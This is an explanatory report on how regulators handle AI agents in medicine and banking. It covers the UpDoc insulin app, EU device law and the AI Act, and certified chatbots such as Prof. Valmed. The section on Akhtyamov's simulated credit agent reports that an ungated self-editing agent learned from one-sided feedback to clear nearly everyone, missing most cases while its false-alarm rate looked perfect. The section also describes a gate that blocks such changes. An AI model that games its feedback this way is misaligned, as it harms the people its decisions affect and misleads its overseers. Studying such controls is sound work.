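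A wrong number is more dangerous when the patient's true reading is low. A patient might say "one sixty, no, sorry, sixty", and the software might keep the first number. At 60 mg/dL she has hypoglycemia and should eat something sweet at once. The software would treat 160 as an ordinary high reading, give no such advice and possibly raise her dose. The 20 percent limit would restrict the increase, but she still would not be told to eat.

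The symptom lock also depends on the conversation. If a patient says "I felt a bit off after lunch but I'm fine now", the software has to record whether she had a symptom. The system stays unlocked if it records none, but if it records one, it tells her to seek medical attention, perhaps unnecessarily. After this happens twice, she may stop mentioning how she feels.

Mistakes can also happen when the agent tells the patient the dose. The Clinical Service may correctly set the dose at 22 units, and a language model may then tell the patient to "stay on 20 tonight and go up to 22 tomorrow". The FDA's documents don't specify whether the dose instruction is fixed text. The app shows the current instruction on the screen, so patients can check it against what they heard. The documents also don't explain what the agent may say if a patient asks something the protocol doesn't cover, such as whether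 to take her insulin if she skips dinner.

No error rate for UpDoc is public, but a hypothetical one shows why small rates matter. Suppose the software records one wrong value in every 1,000 entries, and 10,000 patients each make three entries a day. Without safeguards, it would make 30 errors a day across 30,000 entries. If the app reads each value back and patients catch nine in ten errors, three a day would remain, or about 1,100 a year. Many of these would be harmless, such as recording 150 instead of 115, but some might be harmful.

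The errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly, because speech recognition may work badly for someone with a strong accent, a quiet voice or a television in the background. If all 30 errors fell on the same 100 patients, overall accuracy would still be 99.9 percent, but one in ten of those patients' entries would be wrong, and averaging three readings would protect them much less.

Even so, the design makes testing much easier. Each spoken reading has one right answer, so a computer can check the recorded value against the true one without a pharmacist or another language model. The company could also report separate results for different accents and languages. Testing how well the agent records symptoms would take more work, because clinicians would first have to agree on what counts as a symptom.

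It may be safest to avoid relying on spoken numbers. UpDoc can receive readings directly from a glucose meter or a continuous monitor, so the conversation only has to cover meals, symptoms and insulin taken. In September 2026 the FDA cleared another insulin app for type 2 diabetes, DreaMed's MODI, which bases its dose changes on data from a continuous monitor (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*).

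Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians are still double-checking UpDoc in its first deployments. Their checks should catch unusual doses but are less likely to catch a glucose reading of 60 that was entered as 160, because 160 would look believable in the portal. The doctor would need the recording or transcript to find the mistake.

### Which kinds of care fit the design

Insulin titration suits this design unusually well. Doctors already use written rules for it, the rules depend on only a few facts, and the patient measures the result every day. Most dosing errors are small enough to correct later. When the software can't determine what to do, it can stop and send the patient to a clinician, although that helps less if the next appointment is three months away.

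Treating high blood pressure has many of the same features, and Nayak and colleagues suggest using such systems for it, as well as for heart failure and other diabetes medicines. Innolitics considers them a poor fit for open-ended diagnosis, choosing a treatment, and deciding how urgent a case is without fixed criteria. It expects that products for these uses might need more clinical evidence or the De Novo route.

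This design fits therapy for depression worst, because most of the treatment consists of what the chatbot says to the patient. A company can use fixed rules to handle emergencies and calculate PHQ-9 scores, but it can't move the most important part of the treatment from the language model into a calculator.

Heart failure will be a harder test than insulin. In September 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, selected UpDoc for an award of up to 9.2 million dollars to build an autonomous agent for the condition, with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA taking part (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M*). Some of the facts the agent would need are numbers, such as weight and blood pressure, but others are descriptions. If a patient says that she had to stop halfway up the stairs, a person or a program has to decide whether that is mild or severe breathlessness before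 a fixed rule can use it.

If a language model makes that decision, it is doing part of the doctor's job, even if the dose calculation that follows is still deterministic. Steptoe expects companies to give the model a little more of the decision with each new product. They could do this without changing the calculator, by having the model extract "severe breathlessness" instead of "162".

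## European device law and the AI Act: when a changed system needs a new assessment

UpDoc's clearance is valid only in the United States. To sell the app in the European Union, the company would need a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. The AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in many industries, adds requirements for medical devices, though these don't apply yet. Both laws can require a new assessment when a product changes, but they use different tests to determine when one is needed.

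### Four classes and the notified body

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the class depends on the harm that a wrong decision could do. Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, a German advice center for businesses, summarizes the rule:

| Class | What a wrong decision could cause |
|---|---|
| IIa | Less serious harm than in the classes below |
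| IIb | Serious harm to health, or surgery |
| III | Death or irreversible harm to health |

Most other software is in class I. A notified body has to assess anything from class IIa upwards.

A literal reading would put the tablet agent in class III, which gets the closest scrutiny, because a patient who takes methotrexate every day on its advice could die. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical files of a sample of its products, but for class III it examines the file of every device. Evidence that the maker followed IEC 62304 helps in any class.

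### Reporting a change

Once a maker has a certificate, it must tell the notified body in advance about any substantial change to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. For a class III device, it also needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body decides whether such a change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

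People in the industry usually call these "significant changes". The MDR gives no numerical threshold, and much of the detail is in the contract between the maker and its notified body. As in the United States, the maker first judges whether a change is large enough to report. But the notified body audits the maker at least once a year and can question a decision not to report a change.

### What notified bodies have written about learning systems

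Lawyers and notified bodies have often sorted medical AI into three kinds. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), static AI finishes learning before release, dynamic AI keeps learning after release, and black-box AI provides no explanation of how it reaches a result. These kinds overlap. For example, a language model with fixed parameters is both static and a black box.

In November 2024, Germany's notified bodies replaced their questionnaire for makers of AI medical devices with a joint version written with Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) does not guarantee approval for any of the three kinds, because notified bodies decide each case individually. It acknowledges that makers find it harder to show conformity for "stochastic machine learning techniques" than for explicit, deterministic algorithms.

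A black-box model can still pass the assessment, but the manufacturer has to justify its choice of model and explain why it didn't use a simpler one that is easier to interpret. The manufacturer should also list the alternatives to AI and show that any extra risk is worth taking.

Notified bodies don't currently consider systems that learn in use "certifiable" unless the maker keeps the device operating safely within the scope of its original validation. If learning changes the device's performance beyond some threshold, the notified body may treat this as a significant change, and the maker would need a new assessment before selling the changed device. The questionnaire doesn't specify the threshold.

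This caution has a drawback, because continued learning can make up for a shortage of data during development and help a model handle new kinds of input, according to a paper from VDE, the German engineering association. But the notified bodies' condition is reasonable, since a certificate would mean little if the product could drift away from the version the assessors examined.

A generative chatbot causes difficulties even if it never learns. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes that conformity assessment traditionally depended on getting the same result under the same conditions. Software that samples its replies doesn't do that. Several items in the questionnaire would be hard for the tablet agent's company to answer:

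| Question for the maker | The company's difficulty |
|---|---|
| What range of outputs do you expect, and how do you keep the product within it? | The output is free text, so the company can limit only some of its content |
| Can you reproduce your test results? | Only as failure rates, and only while the supplier offers the same model |
| Which data did you use to train the model? | The supplier chose the data and may not disclose them |
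| Why does a pretrained model suit this task? | The company can answer from its own tests |

The questionnaire is voluntary and doesn't cover the AI Act. In June 2026, Team-NB (2024) still offered version 1 on the questionnaire's web page and promised a comprehensive revision.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment and either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. This covers most AI software from class IIa upwards. Makers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A notified body will normally check these and the MDR's requirements in a single assessment.

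A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that meets both of these conditions:

1. The maker did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose (the European term for intended use).

The Act adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical file at the first assessment. The file also has to explain what will keep the system compliant as it changes.

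Suppose a hospital uses software that analyzes photographs of skin and retrains itself every month. Under its technical file, a new version replaces the old one only if it detects at least 90 percent of melanomas in a fixed set of test images. A version that detects 93 percent is a planned change. If the assessment covered only adults and the company starts offering the software for children, that changes the intended purpose and requires a new assessment.

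The notified bodies' position and the AI Act are therefore closer than they first appear. Both can accommodate a learning system if its maker has set limits that an assessor can check beforehand, but they allow little scope for one that learns freely.

### How this compares with a US plan

The exemption resembles a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but a European maker has to satisfy two laws:

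| | US device law | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a change | Could it significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or make a major difference to the intended use? | For class III, could it affect safety, performance or conditions of use? | Does it affect compliance or alter the intended purpose? |
| Way to settle changes in advance | A PCCP | None in the regulation | A description in the technical file |
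| What the maker describes | The changes, how it will test them and their likely impact | Not applicable | The changes, the resulting performance and the measures to stay compliant |
| Who reviews it | The FDA | Not applicable | Usually the notified body |
| Result of staying within it | No new submission | Not applicable | No new assessment under the AI Act |

A US maker that follows its plan can release the change. A European maker that does the same satisfies only the AI Act and still has to consider whether the change is significant under the MDR. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that the AI Act's requirements add to the MDR's and don't replace them. A notified body that has already reviewed the plan may well agree to a quick check, but the MDR doesn't oblige it to.

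The US rules are also more detailed. The FDA has published long guidance with worked examples, while the AI Act covers planned changes in a few sentences and leaves the practical details to European Commission guidelines.

### Replacing the foundation model

Suppose the tablet agent has a class III certificate and the AI Act's requirements already apply. The supplier of the agent's foundation model announces that it will retire the model in six months, and the company wants to move to the next one. The prompt, the tools and the intended purpose will stay the same.

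Under the MDR, the only question is whether the new model could affect safety or performance. It clearly could, since it composes every reply. The company therefore has to send its plans and test results to the notified body and wait for approval, even if the results are good. Good results may persuade the notified body to issue a supplement instead of requiring a new assessment.

The AI Act's test is less clear. If the company's original file said it would move to the supplier's later models if they passed certain tests, the company could argue that it had planned the replacement. The exemption for learning systems wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't learn, so the company would have to rely on the words "foresee or plan" in the general definition.

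On a generous reading of those words, a company has planned a change if it has named the kind of change and the tests it must pass. On a stricter reading, the assessor must have been able to judge the change itself, which is impossible if the new model didn't exist at the time of the assessment. The stricter reading is more convincing for an agent that writes its own advice, because otherwise a single sentence in the file could exempt every future model, including ones that behave very differently on subjects the tests don't cover.

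If the company hadn't planned the replacement, it would have to determine whether the new model affects compliance. Suppose the notified body accepted a limit of one double-dose error in 1,000 conversations. The old model makes the error in 1 of 5,000 conversations and the new one in 1 of 2,000. Both are well within the limit, so the company could argue that compliance is unaffected. But at 2,000 conversations a day, errors would rise from two every five days to one a day, which is a change in safety under the MDR.

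The company's argument probably wouldn't succeed under the AI Act either. Its preamble gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. Replacing the model that writes the replies looks at least as important.

As with a PCCP, the company would have a stronger case if the model only identified the medicine and the time of the missed dose, but the company would still have to report the change under the MDR.

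An unannounced update by the supplier is harder to fit into either law, because the company can't report or test it beforehand. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026), a paper on agents in banking, recommends precautions much like those the company would take under IEC 62304, including fixed model versions and regular test prompts.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation that covers the models' capabilities and limitations. US device makers can't demand as much from their suppliers. But like a supplier's list of known anomalies, this documentation can't replace a company's own tests.

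### When the AI Act's test begins to apply

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to reach medical devices on August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until August 2, 2028 at the latest. A company that replaces its foundation model in December 2026 therefore has to apply only the MDR's test.

Many guides still give the old dates. According to King & Spalding's *Navigating the Interplay Between EU AI Act and Medical Device Regulations* (2025), the Act was to take effect in phases ending in 2027. The main official guidance on how the two laws fit together, MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025), also gives the old dates. A group of national device authorities published it with the EU's AI Board as a set of answers to common questions, and the publishers intend to keep updating it.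 It isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law with final authority.

Devices already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk requirements take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell an older agent for years without meeting the requirements, then have to meet all of them because its supplier retired the underlying model. This gives companies a reason to keep an old model for as long as possible, even if a newer one would be safer.

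The AI Act's test may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR, which is available in the Council's register. It would move devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, though the Commission could later write similar requirements into device law. The proposal would also change the classification rule so that more software could fall into lower classes. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to these changes, and the present classes remain in force until they do.

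### Prof. Valmed

At least one product that writes its own medical answers has been through a European assessment. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Prof. Valmed became the first AI tool for clinical decision support to get a class IIb certificate from a notified body. VDE isn't an independent source, because it advised the company and co-founded the organization that built the software.

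Prof. Valmed is software for medical professionals. A doctor types a question about a diagnosis or treatment, and the software searches a database of medical sources. A language model then writes an answer from the search results and adds references. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* lists ventilators and infusion pumps as typical devices in the same class.

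The design limits what can go wrong because the model draws on sources the company has chosen, and the reader is a professional who can check the references and reject a bad answer. A patient using the tablet agent would lack the training, and usually the time, to do that.

The tests behind the certificate are not public, but independent researchers have tested the product. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, asked it 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines, four times each, in June 2025. Two raters graded the answers, and a third settled disagreements:

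| Usual grade over four attempts | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 76.2% |
| Inaccurate | 19 | 14.6% |
| Wrong | 9 | 6.9% |
| Refused | 3 | 2.3% |

The grade varied between attempts for 17 of the 130 questions, so a doctor who repeated one of those questions might get a better or worse answer even though the product had not changed. With only 130 questions, the 6.9 percent share of wrong answers is also imprecise (95 percent confidence interval: about 4 to 13 percent).

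Kirschner and colleagues compared Prof. Valmed's results with those of 16 other models or configurations on the same questions. It did significantly better than eight of them and significantly worse than one, a reasoning model that could search only two neurology websites. Prof. Valmed refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death, while no other model refused any. The researchers think the refusals may be a deliberate safety measure, which would be sensible.

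In August 2025 another team tested Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking and OpenEvidence, a free medical chatbot without a CE certificate, on 60 written cases of mostly rare rheumatic diseases. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prof. Valmed's first suggestion was the right diagnosis in 23 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for ChatGPT and 35 percent for OpenEvidence. The differences between individual systems were not statistically significant.

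Kremer and colleagues also found that Prof. Valmed's references often seemed unrelated to the case, and that many came from drug information sheets. Kirschner's team saw no meaningful sign of invented sources, but unrelated references still weaken the main safeguard because they are little use for checking an answer.

Both studies used published cases or questions that may have been in the models' training data, and neither involved real patients. They compared an old version of Prof. Valmed with models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the results are little guide to how it compares today. They do show that a certified product can be about as accurate as uncertified ones.

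The notified body had to decide whether the company's processes and evidence met the MDR's requirements for the tool's intended purpose and users. It didn't have to rank the tool against its competitors. The certificate doesn't cover patients using the tool on their own, or a later version with significant changes that the notified body hasn't seen.

Kirschner and colleagues worry that certification could leave products outdated, because makers must control changes and may need a new assessment to adopt a better model. Their evidence is indirect. Prof. Valmed's exact model is undisclosed, though an earlier report described it as based on GPT-4, and users may not notice when the company updates it. Naming the model on the label, as members of the FDA's 2025 panel suggested, would help here too.

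### Later certificates for documentation tools

In February 2026 the Swedish company Tandem Health announced a class IIa certificate for software that helps clinicians with medical coding, which records diagnoses and procedures as standard codes (*Tandem’s Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*, 2026). The company called it the second product based on a language model to be certified in class II. It later got the same class for its scribe, which drafts consultation notes, according to *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR*.

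It isn't obvious that such tools are medical devices. Blatti (2026), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, examines tools that contribute to a diagnosis without giving the final one. A scribe that only records what the doctor said is close to a dictation machine, but one that adds a likely diagnosis to the note may influence treatment. A company can gain customers' trust by seeking a certificate, but must then report significant changes that an uncertified rival can make immediately.

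These three products show that notified bodies will certify generated text when a professional reads it first. None of them is a chatbot that treats patients directly, and an agent that advises someone alone at home is a much harder case.

### Agents that exceed their purpose

Autonomous agents clearly fit the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after release. They fit less well with the concept of intended purpose, on which both European laws depend. A maker can state that its agent only answers questions about missed tablets, but the underlying foundation model can also discuss depression, pregnancy and chest pain.

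The United Kingdom, which is outside both EU laws, has studied this problem through the AI Airlock, a program in which its device regulator works with companies on products that are hard to assess. One workshop covered only language models, because all the candidate products used them. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* warns that such systems may have capabilities beyond their validated scope, so people may use them in unintended and harmful ways. It adds that frequent updates make it hard to keep track of a device's safety.

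Rules about changes can help with updates, but not when an unchanged agent goes beyond its intended purpose. If a patient asks the tablet agent whether to stop her antidepressant and it answers, the company has modified nothing, so it has no change to report under the MDR or the AI Act. The company would have to discover the problem through monitoring.

The MDR already requires that monitoring. Mirto and colleagues note that its requirements for surveillance after release are binding but much of the guidance on applying them is not, and that engineers still lack established methods for producing the evidence. For the tablet agent, a useful start would be to count the conversations that leave the subject of missed tablets and have a pharmacist read those first.

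## A simulated credit agent that edits its own instructions

Change control usually starts when a person proposes a change. Some experimental agents instead rewrite their own prompts, memory or code after they make mistakes. Without some limit on this, an assessor would have no fixed product to examine.

In a paper from October 2026, Akhtyamov describes a way to keep an agent that edits its own instructions reviewable, and tests it in a simulation. The setting is lending, but a bank supervisor wants much the same things as a medical device regulator: a named change, a recorded test and an approval. The simulation ran no language model, and it tests the control on changes, not how well an AI system can improve itself.

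### Frozen parameters, editable instructions

In this design, the language model's parameters stay fixed. The agent may change only the material around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness includes the instructions, the rules for using tools and the choice of building blocks, such as a check on who owns a company.

This limit exists because people can read a change to the harness. A reviewer can see that a threshold went from 25 to 40 percent, ask why, and restore the old value. Retraining changes a huge number of parameters at once, and nobody can read the difference. But the limit also prevents the agent from learning anything that instructions and building blocks can't express.

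The simulated agent screened 23,000 alerts. Each alert matched a name to one of five categories, such as politicians or people with bad press, and gave the person's stake in a company. The agent had to flag the case if the category counted and the stake was at least 25 percent. After 16,100 alerts, the supervisor reinterpreted the rule in one of three ways:

- The threshold rose, for example to 40 percent.
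- Some categories no longer counted on their own.
- The stake now had to be multiplied along the chain of ownership. Someone who owns 50 percent of a firm that owns 40 percent of the company has an effective stake of 20 percent.

Each reinterpretation had three levels of severity, with ten runs at each level, for a total of 90 runs. In every run, the old instructions now flagged too many people.

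Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones, so the agent got feedback on all of its false alarms and on about one in 20 of its missed cases. An agent that learns from this feedback can seem to improve by flagging fewer cases. A symptom checker could have the same problem, because a hospital notices when a chatbot sends it healthy people but may never hear about the sick people the chatbot told to rest.

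### How the gate decides

Before any change takes effect, it has to pass a gate, which tests it on about 8,000 older alerts with known answers. Suppose a change is meant to reduce false alarms. If it removes b false alarms and adds c new ones among the n cases that should be cleared, the improvement is:

(b − c) / n

The gate requires the whole 95 percent confidence interval for this figure to be above zero. It also allows at most 0.5 percent of the cases the current instructions get right to become wrong.

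In one run, the first proposal was to stop counting people whom an authority had formally designated. This removed 287 false alarms and added 4 among 4,561 cases, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9), which met the first condition. But the agent would also now clear designated owners with large stakes, which made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9 percent) wrong, so the gate rejected the proposal.

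The agent tried small edits first and replaced a whole building block only after repeated failures. In this run, it eventually proposed the multiplied stake with the right threshold. The change reduced false alarms by 26.3 points, turned only 21 correct answers wrong, and passed the gate.

The gate records every decision before a change takes effect. Each record includes a code computed from the previous record, so anyone checking the log can tell if someone has removed or reordered an entry. The simulation did not include a person to approve changes, though a bank could add one.

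### Results with and without the gate

Akhtyamov compared ten versions of the system, called arms. The table below shows their average results on later alerts after a medium-sized change to the categories. The last column shows how many more errors each arm made during the adaptation period than a system that had the right instructions from the start.

| Arm | False alarms | Missed cases | Extra errors |
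|---|---|---|---|
| No rule change | 2.0% | 1.9% | Not applicable |
| Rule change, agent never adapts | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
| Right instructions from the start | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Engineer installs them after 2,000 cases | 2.0% | 1.8% | 455 |
| Self-editing, no gate | 2.0% | 79.7% | 940 |
| Gate using answers under the old rule | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
| Gate, building blocks only | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
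| Gate, small edits only | 3.7% | 1.8% | 266 |
| Gate, small edits only, more attempts | 2.0% | 1.8% | 111 |
| Gate, both kinds of edit | 2.0% | 1.8% | 236 |

The ungated agent's false-alarm rate looks perfect because the agent cleared nearly everyone. In an average run, it missed about 980 of the 1,227 people it should have flagged, while the fully gated agent missed about 22.

Across all 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of older alerts. Without the gate, the agent adopted 550 changes, 309 of which increased errors, and it ended up missing more than 10 percent of cases in 49 runs. The agent without the gate did well when only the threshold had changed, because the visible errors then happened to indicate the right repair.

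The clean record of the 144 admitted changes is weaker evidence than it seems. The audit drew its alerts from the same stream as the gate, so a change that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. The comparison with the ungated agent is more informative.

The gate also depends on people to update its answers. When it used answers from before the reinterpretation, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 with exactly the correct instructions. Someone therefore has to write the new rule as a program that corrects the old answers, and if that person makes a mistake, the gate will favor changes that fit the mistake. In lending, such a program can correct thousands of old cases in seconds because each answer is yes or no, but after a new guideline on missed tablets, pharmacists would have to review thousands of written replies again to decide which were acceptable.

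### What the gate cost

The gate sometimes rejected the correct instructions. After the largest change to the ownership rule, it did so 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. On average, the agent still flagged 18.1 percent of the people it should have cleared.

The cause was random error: the simulation reversed the agent's answer in 2 percent of cases, so the old instructions sometimes gave the right answer by accident. In this scenario the correct instructions change the answer in roughly 21 percent of cases, and in 2 percent of those they turn an accidental right answer into a wrong one. That is about 0.54 percent of all the answers that used to be right, just over the limit. Raising the limit to 1 percent solved the problem in all ten runs and let in no harmful changes.

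A language model would make this harder. In the simulation, the agent got the same cases wrong whichever instructions it used. If a real model made random errors on a different 2 percent of cases each time, then even with an exact copy of the current instructions, it would get about 2 percent of the previously right answers wrong. A gate with a 0.5 percent limit would then reject everything. The bank would have to allow for the noise, probably by running each case several times.

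The gated agent usually made fewer errors than the engineer, but the comparison assumed a delay of 2,000 cases for the engineer. After the largest ownership change, the engineer did better, with 408 extra errors to the agent's 500.

The simulation also made the search easy, because a program picked edits at random from a short list that was certain to contain the right answer. With five categories, two ways to measure a stake and thresholds in steps of 5 points, the agent had only 1,280 possible sets of instructions (2⁵ × 2 × 20), and an assessor could test every one. Akhtyamov suggests describing the permitted edits and the gate in the technical file, so that they count as predetermined changes under the EU's AI Act. That is plausible for so few versions, and the same list might fit into a predetermined change control plan in the United States. An agent that writes its own instructions in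 free text has no such list, and Akhtyamov proposes testing one next.

### The bank supervisors' guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on April 17, replaced US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on controlling models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes fixed rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a simple script or an agent that composes its own replies.

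Under the guidance, banks should still use their own risk management to determine controls for the tools it excludes. But the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

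Akhtyamov argues that this gap strengthens the case for the gate, because the gate turns an agent's changes back into something supervisors know how to review. The argument is reasonable, but no supervisor has reviewed the design.

The gap has since narrowed. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September state bank supervisors published questions and risk tiers for examining AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic systems. It suggests judging risk by what a failure could do rather than by how advanced the technology is, so a simple agent that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated one that drafts memos.

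Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further suggestions for banks: reassessing a system after a material change, adapting validation to output that varies, and monitoring rare harmful events as well as average performance. The framework creates no new requirements, so a bank can use it to prepare for an examiner's questions but not as a procedure for approving an agent's edits to itself.

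### Twenty steps at 95 percent

A gate, like a predetermined change control plan, covers changes to an agent but not variation in how a single version behaves. Akhtyamov makes the same distinction, noting that the log records how the instructions changed but can't guarantee what a hosted model will do with them.

Variation matters more for agents than for chatbots that only reply, because an agent's task may take many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them succeed is:

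0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that is right 95 percent of the time at each step would thus complete the whole task only about 36 percent of the time. To complete it 95 percent of the time, the agent would need to be right about 99.7 percent of the time at each step.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may discover that a search returned the wrong patient's record and repeat the search. If it caught and repaired half of its errors, the success rate would rise to about 60 percent (0.975²⁰). But an unnoticed error can cause others, because every later step may use the wrong record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents work for long stretches between human checks, so an error can persist for many steps before anyone sees it.

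### Counting success on every run

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in consistency. Suppose each completes 80 percent of its attempts at ten tasks. The first always completes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two, while the second has an 80 percent chance of completing any given task on each attempt. If testers repeat each task eight times, the first agent succeeds on every run for 80 percent of the tasks, but the second can be expected to do so for only about 17 percent (0.8⁸).

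The first agent is much easier to make safe because its maker can find the two tasks it fails and remove them from its scope, whereas the second can pass a test on any given task and fail the same task the next day.

The benchmark tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024, measures this consistency. An agent deals with a simulated customer, uses tools such as an order database, and has to follow a written policy. Software then checks mainly whether the database ended up in the right state. The benchmark's metric, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 70/210, or 33 percent.

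In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Models have improved much since then. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7 percent on the telecom tasks in a later version, tau2-bench. If that is an average over single attempts, as headline scores usually are, and failures are independent and equally likely on every task, the chance of eight successes in a row is about 90 percent. An agent with that failure rate would still fail about 13 of every 1,000 customers.

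Medical researchers sometimes repeat questions too, as Kirschner and colleagues did with Prof. Valmed. But *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers evaluate process reliability less consistently than task performance. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert reviews.

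### Evidence about whole sequences

A correct result doesn't show that the agent reached it properly. In a separate simulation, Akhtyamov examined cases where a data source needed for the decision had failed to respond. The agent should have passed these cases to a person, but a simple version decided 55 percent of them. Some of those decisions would have been right by luck, and a test of the answers alone would have counted those as successes.

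Mirto and colleagues therefore argue that testers should examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, which they call a trajectory, and define how much variation is acceptable. For the invented tablet agent, the evidence might include:

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | The agent looked up the prescription, but the search for the leaflet timed out |
| Permission decisions | The software let the agent move a reminder and stopped it from ordering medicine |
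| Overrides | A pharmacist replaced "take it now" with "skip it" |
| Versions | The prompt, model and tools in use that day |
| Triggers for retesting | The supplier changed the model, or overrides doubled in a week |

The maker should set the triggers in advance, at a level that chance alone would rarely reach. Suppose pharmacists review 500 replies a week and normally override about ten. If the overrides are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one week in 300, so a week like that would justify repeating the tests. The trigger would miss problems that the pharmacists also overlook.

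Existing rules require only parts of this. European device law requires monitoring after release, and US guidance expects makers to trace and control changes, but Mirto and colleagues point out that both leave the methods to engineers. Of the 262 papers in their review, 209 appeared in 2025 or 2026, so most of the research on such methods is newer than the laws. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) finds no standard format for tool-call logs or records of permission decisions. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks about agentic systems but doesn't set requirements for them.

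Regulators have good reason to wait, because a format they chose now might be a poor fit for next year's agents. In the meantime, each maker decides what to record, so an assessor can't easily compare two products.

Even when a log is complete, someone has to review the sequence of entries as well as each entry. Suppose the tablet agent may move a reminder by up to an hour, and a patient asks for another hour every evening. A reviewer who checked the moves one by one would approve them all because each is within the limit, but after 12 days the reminder for the evening tablet would come in the morning.

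## The FDA's 2026 proposal: examining devices as clinicians are examined

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, with 26 questions for the public and an October 19 deadline for answers. The central idea is to test these devices somewhat as doctors are tested, with exams, supervised practice and later checks. US device makers may eventually get clearer instructions on what to test and record.

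The paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy, sets no expectations for evidence and takes no position on whether existing law allows its ideas. Formal rules could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI software led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance years after that. In the meantime, policy developed case by case, with predetermined change control plans appearing as early as 2020, before Congress authorized them.

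### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists four positions on the first axis: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis runs from limited to severe. Some of the FDA's examples show how the axes combine:

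| Function | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Only gives information or advice | Limited |
| Advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Directs someone to act | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower than in the next row |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

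Software that only talks can therefore be high-risk. The hypothetical tablet agent tells people to take or skip a dose, and the harm from a wrong answer ranges from trivial to fatal, depending on the medicine. If the company removed methotrexate and similar drugs from the agent's scope, the agent would rank lower on the second axis.

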